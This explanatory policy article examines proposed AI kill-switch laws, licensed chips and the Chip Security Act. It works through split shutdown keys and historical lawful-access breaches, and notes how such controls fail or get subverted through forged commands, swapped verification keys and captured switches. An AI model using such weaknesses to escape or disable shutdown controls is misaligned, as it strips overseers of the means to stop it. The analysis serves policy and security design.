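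If the channel fails, the model keeps running, and the fault may go unnoticed until an emergency. ControlAI's proposed drills, which would take all advanced AI services offline together, would help find such faults. Customers would also learn which of their systems cannot work without AI. But testing the channel does not seem to require interrupting every service at once, and staggered tests of individual services would be less disruptive.

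### Chips that stop without a licence

Most of the proposals for licensed chips date from 2024. Researchers from universities and industry argued in a paper produced with the University of Cambridge that chips are a good place to control AI because they are physical objects that a few companies make. According to HotHardware, the paper's options included letting regulators shut down a chip remotely and making a chip disable itself if someone tried to bypass the controls. HotHardware also mentions the risk of giving hackers "a juicy target".

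Two American organisations, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published similar ideas that January. O'Grady summarises them in an earlier article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. In RAND's version, each licence would allow a chip to do a limited amount of processing before the user needed another licence. RAND also described chips that could communicate only with certain other chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large system without permission. CNAS proposed similar controls but would also require users to report data about their processing to the manufacturer, which would add a risk to confidentiality.

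The manufacturer of such a chip could build in a way to recognise the issuer's signature, along with a counter or clock that the user cannot reset. The issuer would then send a signed licence for that particular chip. The chip would check the signature and run until the licence expired or the processing allowance ran out, then slow down or stop. The licence is a short file, so a user could load it by hand on a machine with no internet connection.

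A mechanism built into the chip works whatever model the chip is running, so it could stop a stolen model or a downloaded open-weight one, which the AI Kill Switch Act cannot do. But it would not reach older chips that lack the mechanism, and CNAS acknowledged that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put it in all new ones. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist but that CNAS says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

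Licensed chips stop working if their licences aren't renewed, so an attacker could cause an outage without the signing key by keeping the licensing office offline until the licences run out. A software fault or a dispute over the agency's budget might have the same effect.

The length of the licence determines how much disruption an outage at the licensing office would cause. Suppose that licences last 30 days, their expiry dates are spread evenly, and every chip renews on its last day. If the office is offline for three days, about 10% of the chips will stop. Renewing each licence ten days early would prevent this, because every chip would always have at least ten days left. But a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model by withholding renewal would then have to wait between 10 and 30 days. A one-hour licence would allow a quick shutdown, but the whole AI industry would depend on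 the licensing office working every hour of every day. Letting the issuer revoke a long licence early would remove the delay, but it would add a remote stop command, which carries the same risks as a government key.

Chips also stay in use for years, and their owners may be unable to fix a hardware flaw without replacing the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy article warns that old chips could remain vulnerable after newer ones improve, and that attackers could disable the systems that depend on them. A single failure could affect more services under this design than under the other two, including many unconnected to the dangerous model.

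### What the Chip Security Act requires

O'Grady says that the Chip Security Act, a separate bill, "mandates a kill switch for the semiconductors themselves". The most recent detailed text does not support this claim. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the original bill in 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced American chips into China. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

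Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. It could be an on-site audit, an electronic location check, or regular confirmation from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose between these methods, so audits are not guaranteed. She also worries that "periodic" audits might give smugglers time to move the evidence.

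For the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 0.8 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 80 kilometres (50 miles) away. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the check could be installed as a software update and would not affect the chip's other work. The check would not stop a chip in the wrong country from running.

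The June text also says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. A geofencing mechanism stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The section also does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States.

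The Act's clause on kill switches means that the Act does not tell the Secretary to require one. It does not prohibit the Secretary from ever doing so, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers alone, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the clause when it concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The Secretary could also require stronger mechanisms later, after a study that may include ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. A future Secretary might cite this power as authority for remote disabling, although the clause would probably make that hard to defend in court.

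O'Grady's claim seems to come from the Senate bill as introduced. His earlier article cites a section that ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and argues that policymakers might well require a kill switch later because RAND and CNAS had recommended similar controls. The worry was reasonable, but the section only ordered a study, and the June text no longer contains that phrase. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also describes a draft of the bill as avoiding mandatory kill switches and leaving measures such as slowing chips down for later study.

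His other concern, that attackers might exploit the location software, also applies to the current text. Supporters reply that the check would reuse secure ways modern chips already have of reporting their condition. That should make the extra risk small, but not zero, and the June text would have the Secretary study whether stronger mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Anyone who stole that record would learn where much of the world's AI computing is and who uses it, so the bill's more immediate security risk may be to confidentiality.

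Much would depend on the rules the Commerce Department writes. In a law-journal note, Shao (2026) supports the bill's aims but criticises its ambiguous language and weak enforcement, which could leave it ineffective while harming the US chip industry.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, it was due to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks' website. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) presents his endorsement as significant.

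The defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December does include new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They do not mention remote disabling, or whether the clause about kill switches survived the negotiations. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These are presumably export permits for using chips over the internet, rather than licences inside the chip.

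### Splitting the key among several holders

Dividing the authority to use a shutdown key can make it safer. Five people could each hold a separate key, and the receiver would carry out a stop command only if at least three of them had signed it. A thief would then need three keys, but the government could still act if two holders were unavailable.

Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being in a thief's hands during a given year, and that the thefts are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. With a single key, the chance that a thief can misuse the switch is 5%. With five keys, the thief needs three, four or all five of them:

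- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.003%
- all five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003%

There are 10 ways to choose three of the five holders and 5 ways to choose four. The total is about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the original risk.

The same calculation gives the chance that the government cannot act when it needs to. If each keyholder is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently, a system with one keyholder fails 10% of the time. A system with five fails only when at least three are unreachable, or about 0.9% of the time. Requiring a different number of keys changes the balance between the two risks.

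| Keys needed | Chance that a thief has enough | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring two or three of five keys makes both theft and failure less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all five makes theft extremely unlikely, but the switch would fail about 40% of the time.

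These figures depend heavily on the thefts being independent. If all five holders use the same signing software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may be able to steal every key. Even a 1% chance of this in a year would raise the risk of misuse from 0.12% to about 1.1%, with almost all of it coming from the shared software. Adding more keyholders would hardly reduce that risk. If every theft happened through a shared flaw, with the same 5% probability as before, the risk would be 5%, the same as with a single key.

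A shared employer causes similar trouble. If all five holders work for one department, a superior could order three of them to sign, or replace those who refused. One corrupt administrator might be able to reset several of their accounts, and a failure of the department's network could make all five unreachable at once. A 2% chance of such a failure would raise the risk of being unable to act from 0.9% to about 2.8%. To be independent, the holders would need to work for different organisations, use different equipment and have no common superior. They might come from the department, a court, the developer and an outside technical body, although assembling three of them at night would take longer than calling one official.

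The method suits a stop command better than a chip licence. If three of the five holders had to sign each renewal, failure to collect the signatures would eventually stop the chips, and an attacker could cause this by keeping three holders offline. It would be safer to make renewal easy and require three signatures only to revoke a licence early.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect against false information. Three honest people with genuine keys may all approve an unnecessary shutdown if they rely on the same mistaken or forged report, so at least some of them need their own way to check what the model has done.

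## What earlier government access mandates led to

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act cite earlier cases in which governments wanted a way into telephones or encrypted data and attackers, they say, exploited it. In several of the best-known cases, however, no law required the access capability, and in the largest one the attackers seem to have got in by other means before they reached that capability.

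### The Clipper chip

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher but let investigators with a wiretap order decrypt them, an arrangement called key escrow. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the chip's best-known flaw. His paper *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) describes how the system worked.

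Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held a share of that key, so neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip then encrypted the temporary key with its own secret key and sent the result with the call, in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. An investigator who had intercepted the call could read the chip's serial number from this block, ask both agencies for their shares, and recover the temporary key.

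To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until a valid one arrived. But it could not check the part investigators needed, because it did not have the sending chip's secret key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other details of the session. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible checksums, so a random block would pass about once in that many tries. A user could test random blocks on their own chip until one passed, then send that one. The receiving chip would accept it, but it would contain nothing useful to an investigator.

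The flaw therefore let users escape the wiretap, but it did not let outsiders listen in. O'Grady's claim that it "let unauthorized parties exploit that same backdoor" is wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, made the distinction in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which quotes Blaze's draft as saying that none of his methods would let an attacker "discover the contents of encrypted traffic". The draft also acknowledged that a 28-minute search was too slow for a telephone call, though the delay would matter less for email.

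There is no report of anyone stealing Clipper's keys either, but hardly anybody used the chip, and AT&T was the only company that built a full product around it. Clipper was also voluntary, although the government had leverage because companies needed a licence to export strong encryption. AT&T had already announced a telephone encryption device without escrow. The government persuaded it to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a significant quantity, and AT&T recalled the original. This harmed AT&T's customers, who lost a device that nobody could tap, but it was not a breach.

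Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his discovery. The growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and the scheme needed special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

Clipper better supports a different worry about shutdown mandates, that the required control may not work. The receiving chip checked whether the block had the right form but not whether investigators could use it. A shutdown test could have the same weakness if it confirmed that a company had sent a stop command but not that the model had stopped on every server.

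### The tapping of the Greek government

For about seven months from August 2004, somebody tapped the mobile phones of roughly 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, several ministers, senior military officers, activists and an employee of the US embassy. The intruders used the wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's own network. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

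Vodafone connected its calls through switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Ericsson's wiretapping system had two parts. One copied the sound of a call to a second line, where police could listen. The other was an optional management program in which staff recorded each court order, so an auditor could compare active taps with the orders on file and find any that were unauthorized. Vodafone received the copying software in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program, so its switches could tap calls and it had no proper way to supervise the taps.

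The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software so that they could start taps directly and send the copied calls to their own mobile phones. They also hid the changes from Vodafone's technicians. For instance, typing six spaces after an innocent-looking command turned off the log and allowed secret wiretapping commands. Vodafone might have taken much longer to notice if the intruders had not updated their software in January 2005. The update interfered with text messages, and the switch produced an error report.

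Vodafone removed the software in March, before the police could trace the intruders' phones, and it lost or destroyed several logs and visitor records. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. By the summer of 2007, investigators had not established who was responsible or how many of the calls had been recorded.

The wiretapping software made the intruders' job easier, since they would otherwise have had to write the copying function themselves. They might have managed it, given that they wrote about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure system and kept it hidden. But a Greek mandate is hard to blame, because the decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, the same day that Vodafone told the government about the taps. Ericsson presumably built the feature because police in most countries use wiretaps, and it was in Vodafone's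 network before the rules and supervision were in place.

Security specialists drew somewhat different lessons. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception attracts abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis found severely lacking. The management program alone might not have been enough, because the intruders kept the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory instead of its official list. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest monitoring from a separate computer that rogue software on the switch cannot alter. The same precaution would suit an AI company's shutdown system, because an intruder who controlled that system would also want to control its logs.

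### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC is a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST included in a standard in 2006. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

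The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it calculates the point sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It also calculates sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number. This is safe unless somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the point sQ, which the output almost completely reveals, and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

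The result reveals the generator's next secret number, which lets the attacker compute every later output. The generator leaves out two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer. Whoever chose Q could have chosen it in a way that let them know d, and nobody else could tell.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. The following year, the American company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls, which businesses and the US government used to protect traffic between their networks. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the firewall's software. Juniper had used its own Q and later said that it passed the output through another generator as a precaution, but a programming error kept that generator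 from running in the default configuration. The same release also lengthened a random number that the firewall sends openly when it sets up a connection. The number went from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs about 26 to exploit Dual_EC.

In 2012, someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. For more than three years, Juniper distributed software containing the intruder's Q, and anyone who knew the matching d could decrypt traffic that passed through the firewalls. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues later installed their own Q on a firewall they had bought and decrypted its connections, which confirmed that the attack works.

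It is still unclear how much traffic the intruders read. Juniper told Senator Ron Wyden in 2020 that the breach seemed to be the work of a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", according to CyberScoop. In 2021, Bloomberg attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

No law required Juniper to use Dual_EC, but employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to it and that the company added it to please a large customer. The Department of Defense declined to discuss the matter. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to be breakable, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. Juniper has never explained how it chose its original Q, so nobody outside the company knows whether the NSA or anyone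 else could use it to break the generator.

Dual_EC made the 2012 attack on Juniper much harder to notice. Adding a way to decrypt traffic to a product that lacks one usually takes extensive changes, but here the intruder only had to replace one constant and a matching test value, and the output looked just as random as before. An intruder who can edit a company's source code can also do a lot of damage without Dual_EC. A secret administrator password also turned up in a version of Juniper's software released in April 2013.

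This is the most relevant precedent for a shutdown key held by the government. The receiver at each AI company would store a public key for checking officials' signatures. An intruder who replaced that key could send stop commands that the receiver would accept, and genuine commands would fail. Regular tests with the real key would reveal the replacement but not a second key added alongside the original, so an inspector would also need to compare the receiver's software with a trusted copy.

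### The elliptic-curve seeds

Dual_EC gave people reason to suspect other cryptography from the NSA. The agency had also supplied a set of elliptic curves for a US standard adopted in 2000, including the one Juniper used for Dual_EC. Each curve came from a "seed" number that the agency did not explain. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

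In October 2026, Anthropic reported that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator. That makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one. A government's involvement in a security standard is a reason to examine it closely, but is by itself weak evidence of sabotage. The NSA could have prevented much of the suspicion by documenting how it generated the seeds. The Department of Homeland Security would face similar suspicion if it kept the design of an AI shutdown system secret, even if the design had no flaws.

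### Salt Typhoon

The clearest case of a legal mandate is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). For 30 years, it has required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. In 2024, US officials revealed that a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into many of these companies.

The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that would also administer much of the AI Kill Switch Act, said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. By December 2024 the campaign had affected around 80 companies in the United States and abroad and about 150 high-value targets, Nextgov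 reported in *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In a letter to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, Senator Maria Cantwell (2025) quoted US officials as saying that the intrusion let China "geolocate millions of individuals".

The evidence mostly suggests that the hackers did not get in through the wiretap system, although people often describe the break-in that way. A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were one target among several and not necessarily the way in. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap equipment. CISA and its partners later recommended ordinary security measures: using stronger passwords on Cisco equipment, turning off an old remote-access feature and managing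 devices from an isolated network.

Officials already knew that the networks were weak. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that CISA had commissioned a report that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in June 2022, but kept it from the public for four years. Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to pass mandatory security standards and prevent the intrusions. That may be too confident, because the report identified weaknesses in SS7, an old system that telephone networks use to exchange information about calls, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in that way. One of them said, however, that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance.

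Most of the harm would probably have happened without CALEA. Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, and hackers who control a network can try to intercept private calls whether or not the police have a wiretap system. But CALEA added a place where the hackers could find out whom the authorities were watching. The wiretap orders carried out under CALEA include surveillance of suspected foreign agents, so the information could have warned China that the FBI suspected some of its spies.

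The mandate also required access for decades without clearly requiring companies to secure their networks. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA obliges companies to protect sensitive telephone information from attackers, a position that EPIC (2025), a privacy group, supported. Ten months later, the FCC (2025) rescinded the ruling, saying that it had misconstrued the law and that the security requirements proposed alongside the ruling would have been ineffective. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create voluntary security practices and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

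The AI Kill Switch Act could repeat this mistake, because it would require a shutdown capability but leave the standards for it voluntary. The department could avoid this by writing security requirements into the rule.

### The British order to Apple

In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. The Washington Post revealed the order the next month. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a user's backups with keys Apple does not hold. Apple could not hand over readable copies without redesigning the feature for all its users. Instead, it stopped offering the feature in Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

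In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second order, this time limited to British users' data.

Apple did not build the access the government demanded, so no attacker exploited it. But British users who wanted the stronger protection could no longer turn it on, which made their backups easier to obtain for the police and for anyone who broke into Apple's systems. A mandate can therefore weaken security even when the company refuses to comply.

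A duty to maintain a shutdown switch should not have this effect on hosted AI models, because their providers would not need to remove any protection. If the duty extended to open-weight models, developers might stop publishing them in the country that imposed it, much as Apple withdrew its feature.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest general case against mandated access. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Bellovin, wrote it in response to FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron, who both wanted companies to be able to give investigators readable copies of encrypted messages.

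"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argues that guaranteed government access to encrypted messages would reverse recent improvements in security. Many services now use a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who steals a company's long-term key cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep a means of decrypting them. It would also make systems more complex, and new features can interact with old ones in ways that create vulnerabilities. Testing would be harder because investigators would want to use the access secretly.

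The master keys would also attract attackers. Security engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues think the police's need for speed would make this impractical. An emergency shutdown has the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because officials may want to act within minutes.

Besides the Greek case, they point out that the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch built to comply with wiretap laws that was submitted to it for testing. This is striking, but most complex software has security problems, so isolating the effect of the wiretap function would require a comparison with similar switches that lack it. They also do not estimate how many lawful-access systems have worked for years without a serious breach, so their list of failures cannot show how often such systems fail.

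Comey replied that the FBI wanted a "front door" with clear rules and court orders, not a secret way in. He accepted that attackers would exploit any vulnerability they found, but saw this as a reason to deal with the risks while designing a product, because investigators would otherwise have to rely on "a patchwork solution" later. If investigators have no access at all, some crimes will go unsolved.

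People still disagree about how much encryption hinders investigations. Blaze wrote in 2011 that, in the latest official report, investigators had encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often get the information from a suspect's computer or another company instead. But strong encryption has become much more common in messaging since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the situation today.

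Comey's argument for planning ahead is stronger for AI than it was for encryption. A provider that builds a shutdown switch into its own service does not have to keep old keys or give anyone access to customers' messages, so it loses much less security. The concern about concentrated targets still applies to any central system that can stop several companies' models.

### From secrecy to shutdowns

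In nearly all of these cases, the attackers wanted information and gained most by staying hidden, as they did for months in Greece and for years in Juniper's firewalls. Customers would soon notice if someone misused a shutdown switch, but they might not notice that someone had captured it. An intelligence service could gain control of a switch in peacetime and wait until a war, when disrupting AI services for even a day might give it a large advantage. The precedents are therefore better evidence that intruders can capture a control unnoticed than of what would happen when they used it.

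Products that already have remote-disable functions provide some direct evidence. One such function is the iPhone's remote erase, which Lieu gave as an example of a familiar kill switch. In 2012, hackers talked Apple's telephone support into giving them access to the account of Mat Honan, a writer for Wired, and then erased his phone, tablet and laptop. In Austin, Texas, in 2010, a former car dealership employee used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars, according to police, through a system meant for buyers who had missed payments. In Poland in 2023, saboteurs stopped about 20 trains by broadcasting the radio tones that trigger an emergency stop. The system had no way to check who was sending them.

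These attackers impersonated someone, borrowed a password or used a channel with no password, and none needed to break any cryptography. Their methods support the worry about forged shutdown orders more than the worry about stolen keys. The cars and trains were soon running again. Honan's case was worse because erasing a device destroys data, whereas stopping an AI model leaves its weights intact.

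Hackers carried out a more serious attack without a dedicated off switch on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They got into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and used ordinary administrative commands to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe, many of which needed replacing. This suggests that a capable attacker can use a provider's normal controls as a kill switch, so rejecting a mandate would not remove the danger. It also shows how much damage an attacker can do through one system that reaches many customers.

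These incidents cannot establish O'Grady's claim that defenders will lose "more often than not". Millions of phones and cars have remote-disable functions, and a few well-known incidents do not show how often people abuse them. None of the incidents involved a government order, and none involved a service that as many organisations depended on as may come to depend on AI.

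## Whether such mandates would spread

A shutdown mandate in one country could affect others. Other governments might pass similar laws, or demand a capability that a company had built for the first government. A shutdown order in one country might also cut off hospitals and businesses in another from AI systems they rely on. Separately, if someone planted a hidden trigger in one model, developers could unknowingly pass it on to the models they build from it.

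### How wiretapping laws spread

In 1993, a year before Congress passed CALEA, the FBI invited police and security agencies from allied countries to Quantico, Virginia, to discuss what they wanted from telephone companies. The Council of the European Union adopted a very similar list of requirements in January 1995. European engineers then wrote technical standards for interception, and manufacturers built equipment to meet them.

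Once interception was a standard feature, governments with few legal safeguards could buy it too. Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German company, supplied a monitoring centre for Iran's telephone network in 2008. When The Wall Street Journal reported this in June 2009, during Iran's crackdown on protests, the company pointed out that the United States and every EU country also required networks to be capable of interception. But Iran might well have obtained such a system without a European supplier. According to Reuters, the Chinese company ZTE agreed to sell Iran's main telephone company a surveillance system in 2010.

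Russia developed its own interception system, SORM, which the journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan trace to KGB research in the 1980s. SORM connects the security service directly to an operator's network, and officers do not have to show the operator a court order. Several other former Soviet states adopted versions of it, so authoritarian governments had a more attractive example to follow than Western law.

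Governments have also cited Western laws to defend their own. In 2015, President Obama objected to a Chinese counter-terrorism bill that would have made technology companies hand over encryption keys. China softened the bill but still required companies to help with decryption, and Li Shouwei, a legislative official, said this was basically what other major countries did. The comparison was awkward for the Obama administration because the FBI was then asking American companies for readable copies of encrypted messages. In 2019, Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss of the Danish think tank Justitia counted 13 countries, including Russia and Venezuela, that had adopted or proposed rules broadly like Germany's 2017 law on removing illegal posts from social networks. Some of these governments cited the German law.

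These citations are weak evidence that the Western laws caused the others, since China and Russia controlled communications long before those laws existed. A Western precedent probably does more to help governments dismiss foreign criticism than to prompt them to pass similar laws. The closest copying has often been between allies. Australia's 2018 law on access to encrypted communications uses "technical capability notices", a term and mechanism taken from Britain's 2016 surveillance law, which was also the basis for the British order to Apple.

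Shutdown is different because governments can often already stop a hosted model within their own borders. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks without a kill-switch law. A mandate could matter more if another government wanted a worldwide stop. Courts have already considered worldwide orders against internet companies. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove certain search results everywhere, though a US court blocked its enforcement in the United States. In 2024, an Australian court declined to extend an order requiring the social network X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. An AI company would find it hard to ignore such an order from a country where it had staff or data centres, and if it regularly rehearsed worldwide shutdowns, it could not claim to be unable to comply.

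The spread of such mandates would be much more dangerous if governments held the switches themselves. If the United States had its own key to the leading models, other large governments would presumably want one too, and might make it a condition of doing business in their countries. Suppose ten governments each held a key that worked without the others, and each key had a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

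### The proposals of 2026

British politicians proposed a shutdown power before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. By early June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed adding one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in one, during an AI security or operational emergency. The amendment is for cases in which AI poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in early September members of the House of Lords called for a similar power, which they considered a "vital safety net".

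Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea about a week later. According to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces part of a BBC report, also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks cutting off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

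This is a good argument against relying on a British off switch to stop an American model. It is less convincing against Sobel's amendment, which would also cover a system running in a British data centre, where the government could stop it. Parliament could still adopt a shutdown power, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely.

The government did want other powers over AI companies. It announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) on 12 October, and a week later tabled its own amendment to the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose was to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers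 over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that did not comply. If a British energy company used an American model, for example, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Britain turned down a shutdown power but sought a form of access, which raises more questions about confidentiality.

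California moved in the opposite direction. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required large developers to be able to shut down their models fully. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Five days later, he named four experts to advise on it. They were to consider, among other options, placing independent inspectors inside AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

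The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers to show in advance that they could carry one out. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. That makes it more of a last resort than the federal power in Lieu and Moran's bill, which does not depend on a refusal. Companies would also have to report a critical incident within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days.

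The plan also calls for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This could cover the internal tests in which the summer's incidents began, and which Lieu and Moran's bill appears to exclude. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

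None of these recommendations is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a separate proposed ballot measure would let a new commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

Feldgoise and colleagues list recent proposals in Congress for AI kill switches, including Lieu and Moran's bill, Senate bill 5417 and a bill by Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican. Kean introduced his AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) also describes the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, which would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents.

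| Proposal | When it appeared | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment | By early June | Let a UK minister order AI systems or data centres to shut down | Unlikely to pass because the government opposes it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Require a shutdown capability and let Homeland Security order its use | In a House committee |
| House of Lords' call | Early September | Create an emergency shutdown power in the UK | Rejected by the government |
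| California executive order | 18 September | Have state agencies and experts develop proposals, including a kill switch | Recommendations published 18 November; no shutdown law yet |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | 24 September | Require a kill switch | Introduced in the House |
| Senate bill 5417 | By mid-November | Require a kill switch | Introduced in the Senate |

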